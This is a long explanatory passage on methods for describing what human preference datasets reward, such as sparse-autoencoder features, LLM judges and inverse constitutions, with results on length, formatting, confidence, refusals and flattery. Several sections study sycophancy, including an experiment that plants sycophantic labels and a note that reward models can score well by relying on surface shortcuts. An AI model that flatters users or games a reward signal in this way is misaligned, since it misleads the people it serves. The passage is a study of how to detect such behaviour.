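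The features must also be able to take negative values, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't allow because its ReLU turns them into zero. For example, a feature for refusal should be positive when response A refuses and B complies. It should be negative when B refuses and A complies, because the embedding difference points the opposite way, and near zero when both or neither refuse. With a ReLU, a zero could mean either that only B refused or that the responses didn't differ in refusal. Movva and colleagues found that, with the ReLU in place, the network learned the same concept twice, once for each response. After they removed it, a single feature covered both cases.

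To check whether the autoencoder did better than simpler methods, they replaced it with two other ways of getting 32 features and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. One took the 32 embedding numbers that varied most. The other used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions of greatest variation but doesn't limit how many of them can be used to represent a pair. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features received a description that passed the fidelity test explained below, compared with 12.7 of the embedding numbers and 4.9 of the principal components.

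### Naming the features and testing the names

To name a feature, WIMHF gives GPT-5 five response pairs, with their prompts, from the top 5% of the feature's values. It instructs GPT-5 to describe response A in a short, concrete phrase. When B has the property and A lacks it, the phrase has to be a negation, so WIMHF's lists contain entries such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions". WIMHF also tells GPT-5 that the two responses differ along a single axis, although about four features are active in a typical pair. Five examples help GPT-5 ignore the other differences, but a difference that happens to recur in all five can still end up in the name. WIMHF therefore repeats the process with five different samples and keeps the name with the highest fidelity.

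Fidelity measures how well a feature's description matches its values. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judges 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. It answers +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's signed values. WIMHF drops a feature if this correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of features tested.

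This test is fairly lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs and 32 features. The average fidelity across the seven datasets was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. A name that passes is very unlikely to be unrelated to its feature, but it can still fit loosely. The test also leaves out pairs in which the feature is inactive. The name "uses lists" could therefore score well for a feature that responds only to long bulleted lists of travel tips, even if the name also fits thousands of the pairs left out.

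Names based on the strongest examples can instead be too narrow. In the HypotheSAEs experiments, a feature that responded to European leaders in general could be given a name about Napoleon, because he dominated the articles with the highest values. WIMHF uses the top 5% of examples, so its names also risk being too narrow.

To test whether the descriptions depend on the embedding model or the random seed used in training, Movva and colleagues reran WIMHF on HH-RLHF with a different, openly available embedding model, and separately with a different seed. They then matched each description to the most similar one from the other run. Many of the matches they print are close. For instance, a feature about physical harm, punishment or death is matched with one about hurting others or making them suffer. Other matches lose something important. One description concerns responses that withhold instructions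 for a harmful or rude act, but its counterpart concerns brief responses without specific information and doesn't mention harm.

### From features to preferences

Only the last step uses people's choices. For each feature j, WIMHF fits a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose response A, z_j is the feature's value, ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count between the responses, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The program rescales z_j and ℓ_Δ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient β_j shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length.

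If β_j is 0.4, a rise of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that A is the winner by e^0.4, or 1.49. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.49 to 1, which raises a 50% chance to about 60%. An 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, rises only to about 86%. The log-odds increase by 0.4. The paper mistakenly states that they are multiplied, which would change nothing at a 50% chance, where the log-odds are zero.

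Because β_j refers to one standard deviation across the dataset, it also depends on how common the feature is. If two features have equally strong values and equal effects where they are active, but one is active in 4% of pairs and the other in 45%, the rarer one's coefficient will be only about 0.3 times as large. WIMHF therefore also reports a win-rate change, which separates effect from frequency. It discards the pairs in which the feature is zero, replaces z_j with a variable D that is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and fits the regression again. The win-rate change is the average difference between the two predictions over the N remaining pairs:

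$$\Delta\text{win-rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma\,\ell_{\Delta,i}) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma\,\ell_{\Delta,i})\Big]$$

The win-rate change is easy to misread because it is twice the feature's lift above an even chance. Suppose the more polite response wins 60% of the time, whatever its length. Response A then wins 60% of the pairs in which it is more polite and 40% of those in which B is, so the win-rate change is +20 points, although the more polite response wins only 10 points more often than chance. Apart from the adjustment for length, the win-rate change is the same quantity as κ in Feedback Forensics. The share of pairs in which a WIMHF feature is active corresponds to coverage.

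### Limits of the design

WIMHF embeds the responses but not the prompt, and this omission matters most for flattery. WIMHF can find open compliments because they appear in the response, but it may have no feature for "agrees with the user's stated opinion". GPT-5 reads the prompt when it names a feature, but the list of features is already fixed by then.

Movva and colleagues reply that adding the prompt hardly improves predictions. They suggest that a response often reveals the relevant part of its prompt, as in one that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". They compared three regressions on embeddings by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pair won by response A higher than a random pair won by response B (0.5 is chance). The average AUC was 0.717 with responses alone, 0.722 with prompt and response together, and 0.726 with added terms for the interaction between the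 two. The interaction terms are the most relevant test because the responses are in random order, so a prompt alone can't favour either one. On HH-RLHF, these terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which the researchers acknowledge as a sign that prompts may matter more in some datasets.

A small average gain is weak evidence that nothing important is missing. If agreement with a mistaken user decided 2% of the choices, a model that could only guess on those pairs would lose about one percentage point of accuracy. The gain also can't be traced to particular combinations of prompt and response, because Movva and colleagues left training an autoencoder on those combinations to future work.

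Accuracy is also largely untested. Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues used a language model to filter out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, while keeping doubtful cases. They excluded such questions because correctness may dominate people's choices and because embeddings are unlikely to encode it. For example, two explanations of the Electoral College that differ only in the number of electors would probably have almost identical embeddings. WIMHF can therefore detect a preference for confident answers, but it can't determine whether people still prefer them when they are wrong.

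Each regression includes only one feature and controls only for length, so if confident responses won because they were more specific, WIMHF would attribute the whole effect to confidence, even if it also had a feature for specificity. Controlling for length also doesn't show whether people like length for its own sake. The control is optional, and when Movva and colleagues leave it out, features that resemble length appear among the expressed preferences.

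*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to control for variables the researcher chooses. The paper cites a finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party, mainly because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. One of its methods subtracts the average of each subgroup, here each state, from both the features and the outcome, so that only differences within states count. It also gives small subgroups more weight.

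Their other method lets a feature's effect vary between subgroups, which helps when the effect changes direction. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of practical and emotional questions, and confident answers win 60% of the time on the practical ones and 40% on the emotional ones. WIMHF would estimate an effect of zero, although confidence matters for both. When Xu and colleagues built a dataset in which the differences reversed between two periods, only this method recovered them. They did not apply either method to preference data, where the same adjustments should be possible because the features are determined before the regression. But a researcher has to choose which variables to hold fixed, so the analysis again depends partly on suspecting the right ones in advance.

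The last difficulty is that the regression uses the feature's numerical values, not its name. Movva and colleagues accept that a few words will rarely capture everything a continuous feature responds to. For example, a feature named "refuses the request" might be active in 1,000 pairs. In 600 of them, one response actually refuses, and it loses 80% of the time. In the other 400, one response is merely vague, and it loses half the time. The feature's win-rate change would be −36 points, compared with −60 for actual refusals, so someone who reads only the name would underestimate how much people dislike refusals.

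Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values, not just the most extreme. To compare datasets, they had GPT-5-mini judge which response better fitted each of 12 descriptions, in up to 10,000 pairs per dataset, and calculated win-rate changes from its answers. These figures depend on the LLM judge, as in Feedback Forensics, but they measure the property that the description names.

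## Tests where the correct description is known in advance

If a method finds that annotators preferred lists, nobody can look up whether lists influenced their choices. If it finds nothing about flattery, either the annotators didn't reward flattery or the method missed it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), a paper on how preferences vary from person to person, raises the second problem for real data and partly addresses it by planting a preference and checking that its method can find it. Researchers have tested description methods similarly. They either use a dataset with a documented difference between its two sides or create the difference themselves, then compare the method's output with the known answer.

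### Documented differences in 54 tasks

Zhong and colleagues ran their 2022 system on 54 datasets that divide texts into two classes by properties such as topic, stance or grammaticality. People had already described what the texts in each dataset's positive class have in common. The researchers graded the system's top five descriptions for each task against the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had written them, and counted only the highest grade.

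| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Only correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no tuning, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, no tuning, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| Stock descriptions only, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

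To tune the proposer, the researchers collected 302 descriptions and had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one. They then trained the proposer to infer the description from five texts that fit it and five that don't. The bottom row shows a control that could only repeat those 302 descriptions. It did far worse than the tuned models, so the tuned models had not simply memorised their training material.

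The control also produced the most descriptions that were only correlated with the right answer. The paper's example is "people need shelter" for texts that report an earthquake. Checking more examples won't necessarily remove such a description, because it predicts the class. In preference data, "is more detailed" could similarly appear as the description when the actual difference is correctness.

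The accepted answer can also be wrong, as it was for the SUBJ dataset. A closer parallel to the search for unwanted preferences comes from MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell that one sentence contradicts another. Other researchers had already shown that its contradictions contain words like "not" and "never" unusually often, which lets a model guess the label without comparing the sentences. When Zhong and colleagues gave their system the two classes, it returned "contains a negative statement", which describes this side effect of how people built the dataset rather than what the label means.

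### A planted difference with a distraction

Real collections usually differ in several ways at once. To test D5, the version of the system that takes a stated goal, Zhong and colleagues had a language model write 300 pairs of collections, called SYND5. The collections in each pair differ in two of three respects: topic, genre and language. For example, every text in collection A might be in English and every text in B in French, while 60 to 100% of the texts in A are about sports and the same share of B is about art. If the goal is to compare topics, the correct description is "is sports-related", and "is in English" counts as wrong even though it is true and the more obvious difference.

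With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top description matched the planted one in 27% of problems when the prompt stated the goal and in 15% when it didn't. These rates were 8% and 5% without the validator, which checks proposals on more texts. An older model, text-davinci-003, reached 12% with both the goal and the validator, and 2% with the validator but no goal.

These scores are low next to the earlier 76%, but the test was stricter because it considered one description instead of five and accepted only an equivalent meaning. The distraction makes the result relevant to human feedback. In many preference datasets, length is probably a distraction like French, so noticeable that it hides the difference a researcher cares about. Someone who asks only how chosen and rejected responses differ should expect length to come up first.

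### Tests with newer models

Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable than GPT-3 or the original GPT-4. Later tests use different data and scoring rules, so they don't show how much a current model would improve on 76% or 27%. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that methods for describing differences between models still had no established evaluation criteria.

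*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* includes two tests where the true difference is known. One used film descriptions labelled by genre, and the other used responses that a single model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the five features that differed most with the true difference and gave 1 point for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Some features matched the difference directly, but others needed interpretation. For example, one of the top features for an "organized" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

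In a harder test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features revealed the combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. This supports using numerical methods when a difference is rare, although a user would still have to pick the interesting combinations out of a long list. But the autoencoder had 65,536 features, so the result doesn't carry over to WIMHF, which has only 32.

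HypotheSAEs has also been tested on data with known answers. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that these tests measured how well the proposed features matched the true ones and how many of the true ones they covered. Without the coverage measure, a method could score well by finding one planted difference and missing four. But none of these tests used labels that recorded a choice between two responses.

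Most newer tests also rely on a language model to decide whether two descriptions match. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) checked this step on more than 1,000 descriptions of image collections. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave the same score as a human for 80.3% of them on a three-point scale. The average error was 0.104, so nearly all the disagreements must have been by half a point. The judge is accurate enough to rank methods that differ a lot, but not methods with similar scores.

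### Planted preferences

Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) on small preference datasets that they generated from rules, with three rules per dataset and ten pairs per rule. One dataset used rules that they expected neither people nor models to care about: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. Another rewarded truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed the labels of the second. They then reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a dataset of real human preferences.

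They scored each constitution by comparing an LLM judge that followed it with the same judge when asked only to pick the best response. The judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic sets and GPT-4o for the AlpacaEval results below. The last column gives the score from reversing the judge's own answers.

| Dataset | Judge alone | Judge with constitution | Judge's own answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
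| Synthetic, neutral rules | 38% | 87% | 62% |
| Synthetic, rules the judge shares | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Synthetic, those rules reversed | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 73% | 68% | 28% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | 27% | 66% | 72% |

The synthetic results show that the procedure can work, but the task was very easy. All ten pairs for a rule answered the same question, such as what the capital of the US is. The researchers also scored each constitution on the 30 pairs it came from, so a principle could succeed by fitting those texts. One constitution for the reversed set contained an instruction for the judge to select incorrect details about the US capital, which would be useless on any other topic.

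ICAI still didn't produce exactly one principle per rule. When Findeis and colleagues limited it to three principles for the three neutral rules, the judge reconstructed 75% of the choices on average. It needed five principles to reach 87%, because some of the generated ones were duplicates or didn't capture a rule.

The paper gives the colour rule for the neutral set as preferring green, but the best constitution for that set favours blue. That constitution reconstructed 29 of the 30 choices, which would be impossible if it had the ten colour pairs the wrong way round. The labels therefore probably rewarded blue, and the rule as stated in the paper is probably a mistake.

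### Why reversed labels tell more

On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often without a constitution than with one. A score of 68% is therefore little evidence of the constitution's quality, since GPT-4o would have made most of the same choices with an uninformative one. When the labels were reversed, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of them without a constitution and 66% with one, so the increase must come from the constitution's content. On a larger sample, with 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

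Without ICAI's testing and filtering steps, agreement on the reversed labels was only 41%. Showing the proposer five pairs at a time instead of one raised agreement on these labels from 66% to 72% but lowered the score on the reversed synthetic set from 84% to 69%.

A low score can be due to the model applying the descriptions rather than the descriptions themselves. With the same constitutions, written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved only from 36% to 39% on the smaller sample. Claude 3 Opus, given the constitution that had fitted the training pairs best, improved from 24% to 59%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker model, apparently couldn't depart far enough from its usual judgements to follow them.

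Reversing GPT-4o's own answers scores 72% (last column of the table), so a constitution containing only "select the worse response" might have done as well as the one that scored 66%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model reverse its judgement even on pairs the principles don't cover. The experiment is good evidence that ICAI responds to the labels and doesn't merely repeat GPT-4o's preferences, but much weaker evidence that it identified the particular qualities people had valued. The experiment with neutral rules tests that better, because neither following nor reversing the judge's preferences scores close to 87%, but its data were artificial.

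### Closer to real preference data

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* built a test from 150 pairs of real conversations in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. It kept each rejected response and replaced the chosen one with a GPT-4o rewrite of the rejected response that followed one of five known principles. ICAI and two modified versions of it reconstructed 92 to 94% of the choices in 50 test pairs (one pair is two percentage points). On unaltered pairs from the same source, all three reached about 61%, while a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reached 57%.

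The drop from over 90% to 61% is the best available indication of how much easier planted preferences are. But even the 90% is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and an older model wrote every rejected one, so the two sides probably differed in fluency and much else besides the principle. A judge may also favour the less harmful response whatever its instructions. The researchers attribute the irrelevant principles' 62.5% score on the rewritten pairs to this tendency.

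A language model also rated how similar the generated principles were to the planted ones, from 1 to 10. The generated lists scored 5.0 to 5.4, but the planted list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the scale can't show how close the match was.

Unlike planted rules, real preferences are often numerous, inconsistent and hard to put into words. A weak preference may also be undetectable because there is too little data. Suppose the two responses differ in flattery in 10% of pairs, and people choose the more flattering one in 55% of those. Even with a judge that always recognises flattery, a researcher would need about 780 pairs that differ in flattery, or 7,800 pairs in total, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. By comparison, ICAI's synthetic sets had 30 pairs each.

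Preferences can cancel out between people as well as between kinds of question. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* planted different preferences in different simulated users. In one run, a single preference direction for all users predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark with 351 planted mechanisms, including effects that hold only in a subgroup, change direction when another variable changes, or reverse when subgroups are combined. The benchmark uses tables of variables, not text, but researchers could plant the same patterns in preference pairs.

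### Flattery and overconfidence

No published test seems to plant a preference for flattery or overconfidence in realistic preference data and then check whether one of these methods describes it. This is a serious gap, because these are the preferences developers most want to catch.

The closest experiment is by Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response, as rated by language models. In a separate version, they reversed 6.56% to favour the longer response. They then trained a reward model on each altered dataset and estimated how much each training pair raised or lowered the model's error on a small set of trusted pairs. They treated pairs that raised the error as suspect.

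The method ranked a random altered pair above a random unaltered one 71% of the time for sycophancy and 80% for length, where guessing would give 50%. Length was easier to detect than sycophancy with every method Min and colleagues tried, and they attribute this to sycophancy's dependence on context.

Their method finds suspicious pairs but doesn't describe what is wrong with them. The researchers also have to know in advance which problem to look for. To find sycophancy, they supplied 171 trusted pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and objective. A description method would have to find the pattern without that hint.

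The same altered data would be a reasonable test for an automatic description method. Reversing 4.17% of the labels makes the more sycophantic response the preferred one in about 625 additional pairs. This would raise the strength of "is more sycophantic" in Feedback Forensics by about 0.08, provided its judge recognises sycophancy in the same pairs. With 15,000 pairs the sampling error is below 0.01, so if the method didn't report the change, the cause would probably be the proposer or the judge rather than too little data.

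## What the methods report about real preference datasets

Most published findings about named preference datasets come from two of these methods. Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF on seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and the Reddit data from Stanford Human Preferences. Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics to measure the 40 traits on its list in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM.

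WIMHF's win-rate change holds length fixed, but Feedback Forensics' κ (strength divided by coverage) doesn't. A κ of 0.24, or a win-rate change of 24 points, means that the response with the trait wins about 62% of the pairs whose responses differ in that trait. The table gives κ for ten of the traits, with coverage in brackets.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has more structured formatting | 0.24 (71%) | 0.50 (47%) | 0.46 (20%) |
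| Is more verbose | 0.16 (96%) | 0.35 (96%) | 0.27 (94%) |
| Makes more confident statements | 0.23 (43%) | 0.29 (22%) | 0.22 (44%) |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | −0.18 (27%) | 0.06 (14%) | −0.04 (36%) |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.13 (17%) | 0.47 (14%) | 0.15 (7%) |
| Agrees with user even if incorrect | 0.29 (5%) | −0.36 (2%) | −0.08 (5%) |
| Refuses to answer | −0.75 (7%) | 0.18 (5%) | −0.33 (16%) |
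| Uses more casual language | 0.20 (12%) | 0.20 (7%) | −0.30 (17%) |
| Uses more humour | 0.38 (5%) | 0.46 (2%) | −0.16 (1%) |
| Is more offensive | 0.74 (1%) | −0.70 (1%) | −0.43 (2%) |

Each dataset contributed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 pairs, so the figures for the rarest traits come from a hundred pairs or fewer. The two methods also used different pairs, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, while Findeis and colleagues kept them.

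### Length and formatting

According to both methods, Arena's voters prefer formatted responses. WIMHF reports that Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raises a response's win rate by 19 points at equal length, and that the two responses differ in formatting in 45% of pairs. In Feedback Forensics, structured formatting has the highest strength of all 40 traits on Arena, with a strength of 0.17 and a κ of 0.24. The two estimates are close even though only WIMHF controls for length, so voters don't seem to choose formatted responses just because they are longer.

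PRISM's strength for structured formatting is 0.09, about half of Arena's, because few of its responses differ in formatting. Where they do differ, the better-structured response wins 73% of the time, compared with 62% on Arena. The largest effect WIMHF found in any of the seven datasets is in Community Alignment, where writing in prose instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points. None of WIMHF's 24 features for HH-RLHF concerns formatting, which suggests that the replies in that dataset seldom differ in it.

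In Feedback Forensics, the trait "is more verbose" has a strength of 0.16 on Arena, 0.26 on PRISM and 0.34 on MultiPref, so the more verbose response wins about 58%, 64% and 68% of the time. But an LLM judge decided which response was more verbose, which is less stable than a word count. Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics and VibeCheck to score the same ten traits on the same 1,000 MultiPref pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both. The signs agreed for eight traits. For verbosity, Feedback Forensics gave 0.23 and VibeCheck gave zero. Since the pairs and judge model were the same, the gap probably comes from how each tool words its question to the judge.

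Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, counted words and characters in HH-RLHF. Chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected texts 940, and chosen texts are 2.87 words longer on average. The examples they print contain whole conversations, so these averages probably include earlier turns that both sides share. Shared turns don't change the 16-character difference, but they make it a smaller percentage of the average length than it would be for the final replies alone.

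A small average difference also doesn't prove that length is irrelevant. If slightly longer replies won most pairs but much longer ones lost a few, the average could be near zero. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model the length of each response as a separate input, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.74 to 0.77, so length helped predict the choices.

The names of WIMHF's features aren't enough to settle questions about length. On Reddit, the feature named "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while the one named "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. Both estimates hold word count constant, and someone would have to read the response pairs to learn how the two features differ.

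### Surface patterns that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids the judge by turning each description into code. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns, and writes each one as a short expression that is true or false of a text. UNMASK then tests whether each expression is associated with a label, and repeats the test on held-out data. In MNLI, the dataset of contradictory sentences mentioned earlier, one pattern is the word "never", which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradictions.

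UNMASK can also test whether a trained classifier relies on a pattern. A language model removes the pattern from a text while keeping the meaning, and UNMASK measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. The test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns found in MNLI and that RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six, so the two models had learned different shortcuts from the same data.

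Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and report finding interpretable patterns associated with its labels. They ran only the discovery and statistical stages, as a qualitative case study, so the result doesn't show that any reward model uses those patterns. RewardBench 2 sets one good response against three bad ones in areas such as mathematics, instruction following and safety. The patterns aren't evidence of a preference among annotators, because the benchmark's makers set the standards for which response counts as good. Such a pattern could still help a reward model score well for the wrong reason.

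Code can count words, headings or stock phrases, but it is much less suited to confidence and flattery.

### Confidence

In HH-RLHF, a response that "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer" has a win rate 14 points lower at equal length, and the feature is active in 23% of pairs. The description covers both admitting ignorance, such as not knowing how many electors there are, and changing the subject, so it is unclear from the win rate which of these the crowdworkers disliked. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on such choices may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether.

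In PRISM, asserting definitive opinions lowers a response's win rate by 8 points, and declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic lowers it by 14. Feedback Forensics nevertheless finds that PRISM's participants favoured "more confident statements", with a strength of 0.10. These findings are compatible if people like firm statements of fact but not firm opinions on controversial topics such as abortion. Length could also explain much of the Feedback Forensics result.

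The strength for confident statements is also 0.10 in Arena, and nobody has published a figure that controls for length. A rough calculation suggests that length doesn't explain all of the preference for confidence. The more confident response won 61% to 62% of the pairs that differed in confidence, while the more verbose response won 58% of the pairs that differed in verbosity. If confidence mattered only through length, and length had the same effect in every pair, the confident response could win at most 58% of the time, even if it were always the longer one, and the gap between that limit and the observed rate is well beyond sampling error.

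But length may matter more in the pairs that differ in confidence, and formatting or correctness could account for the rest. By the same calculation, length could explain the whole effect in PRISM and MultiPref if the confident response is longer in about nine out of ten pairs.

WIMHF, which controls for length, finds that "cautious, noncommittal framing" lowers the win rate on Arena by 21 points. This suggests that Arena users dislike hedging, but the feature includes disclaimers and probably overlaps with refusals, so it doesn't show that they prefer a confident tone.

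Confidence is also hard to measure because judges disagree about what counts as confident. Its strength in MultiPref is 0.06 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and 0.21 with GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 pairs labelled by experts. Findeis and colleagues compared responses from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-4o. GPT-5.1-Chat was less confident with Gemini as the judge (a strength of −0.12), but clearly more confident with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.44). People find confidence hard to judge too. When two of the researchers labelled pairs by hand, they agreed on which response was more confident in 67% of the cases where both thought the trait applied.

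### Refusals

The strongest effect WIMHF finds on Arena is against responses that refuse the user's request, which have a win rate 31 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active. They found that one model had rightly declined a harmful request, often for sexual or exploitative fiction, and the other had written what the user asked for. Voters nearly always chose the response that complied, so a reasonable dislike of overcautious models does not explain their votes in these pairs.

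The pairs where the feature is most active may not be typical. Pairs where it is weaker may include many refusals of harmless requests, and the published analysis doesn't estimate how many refusals were correct overall. But another feature supports the same conclusion. Responses that avoid sexual or intimate roleplay have a win rate 14 points lower, and this didn't change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

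Feedback Forensics reports a much larger effect for refusals on Arena, with a κ of −0.75. By that measure, the refusing response wins only one pair in eight, compared with about one in three according to WIMHF. The length control may explain part of the gap, because refusals tend to be short. Another part probably arises because the WIMHF feature is also active in pairs without the refusals it is named for. It is active in 16% of pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset. Nearly half of the pairs behind WIMHF's 31-point figure therefore contain no explicit refusal, which likely dilutes the effect.

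When Movva and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on Arena, none of its top ten principles suggested that voters favoured unsafe responses or Markdown. It returned broader principles, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". Movva and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but the omission matters to anyone who relies on a short list of principles to find safety problems.

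### Sustainability in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability and eco-friendly options have a win rate 34 points lower. The pairs that Movva and colleagues print suggest that annotators disliked getting environmental advice they hadn't asked for, rather than environmental advice in general. One user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen response suggests a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one says sustainability should come first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. Another user wants help with building a first website, and the rejected response starts with the environmental impact of web hosting.

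These responses probably exist because Meta had the model write candidates that represent diverse values, so a candidate could take an environmental angle on any question. Other features fit this explanation. Practical answers that don't turn the question into an ethical or systemic critique gain 36 points, and responses that offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lose 25. The annotators seem to have wanted answers to the questions they asked. One even praised a response about paella in Barcelona for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients.

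Movva and colleagues add that 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, but this is weak support because the figure combines the two groups. The effect of sustainability in their data also varies significantly with annotators' politics, so values may well play some part. A direct test would estimate the effect separately for questions where the environment is relevant. Unless those questions are distinguished from the rest, a reward model trained on this data could learn to score environmental advice lower even for a user who wants it.

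### Flattery

Researchers studied flattery in preference data before these methods existed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues listed features in advance and had a language model label pairs from HH-RLHF for each one. They then fitted a regression to predict people's choices from all the features together. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. This result is more convincing than a simple correlation because the regression controlled for the other listed features, but it could only test features the researchers had thought of.

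WIMHF, which starts without such a list, didn't recover this finding. It produced 160 features with usable names across the seven datasets, and none describes agreement with the user's opinion. The closest ones in HH-RLHF concern affirmation: substantive advice gains 6 points over "brief enthusiastic affirmation", while general affirmation and good wishes make no difference. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because WIMHF's features leave out the prompt.

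In Community Alignment, responses gain 12 points when they frame things optimistically and leave out social and systemic critique. Reddit's readers, by contrast, favour responses that take a critical stance and emphasise negative consequences, which Movva and colleagues call an anti-sycophantic preference. Neither feature measures flattery directly. A response can be optimistic about a holiday without agreeing with anything the user said, and the critique left out in Community Alignment may have been irrelevant, like the advice on sustainability.

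Feedback Forensics tests for flattery and finds it. In MultiPref, the response that compliments the user's question wins about 73% of the pairs that differ in this respect. The response that agrees with the user "even if factually incorrect" wins about 64% of the time on Arena but loses more often than it wins in MultiPref. These effects are easy to overlook in a ranking by strength, where the compliments score 0.06 and the agreement 0.02.

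They are also uncertain. None of them controls for length or friendliness. The ten traits that the researchers checked by hand didn't include flattery.

Findeis and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck on MultiPref without a predefined list of traits, and the two tools produced 27 descriptions in total. Most concern detail, structure, clarity or tone, and none mentions praise, agreement or confidence. Flattery appeared only when it was already on a list of traits to test.

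### Where datasets contradict one another

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, appear in almost every dataset, but others reverse from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues had one LLM judge apply the same 12 descriptions to five datasets, so differences in wording can't explain the reversals. Giving flippant jokes instead of advice helps a response on Reddit and Arena but hurts it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, while in PRISM the largest of the 12 effects is a dislike of informality.

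Feedback Forensics also finds that casual language is favoured in Arena (κ = 0.20) and disfavoured in PRISM (κ = −0.30). In MultiPref, preferred responses tend to be more casual and humorous, as in Arena, but less offensive, as in PRISM. The datasets therefore can't simply be ranked from strict to permissive.

The reversal on safety is more serious. On Arena, a response loses 31 points for refusing, whereas in HH-RLHF it loses 14 for going along with violent or illegal requests. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, it loses 34 for fulfilling a harmful request. This doesn't prove that the people judging the responses hold opposite values, since an Arena visitor who asks for a sexual story wants to read it, while many HH-RLHF crowdworkers were told to identify the more harmful reply. Even within a single dataset, preferences may depend on the subject. When Vodrahalli and colleagues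 had GPT-4o guess the reasons for Arena votes, it hardly ever mentioned humour for computer science questions but mentioned it more often for the arts and humanities.

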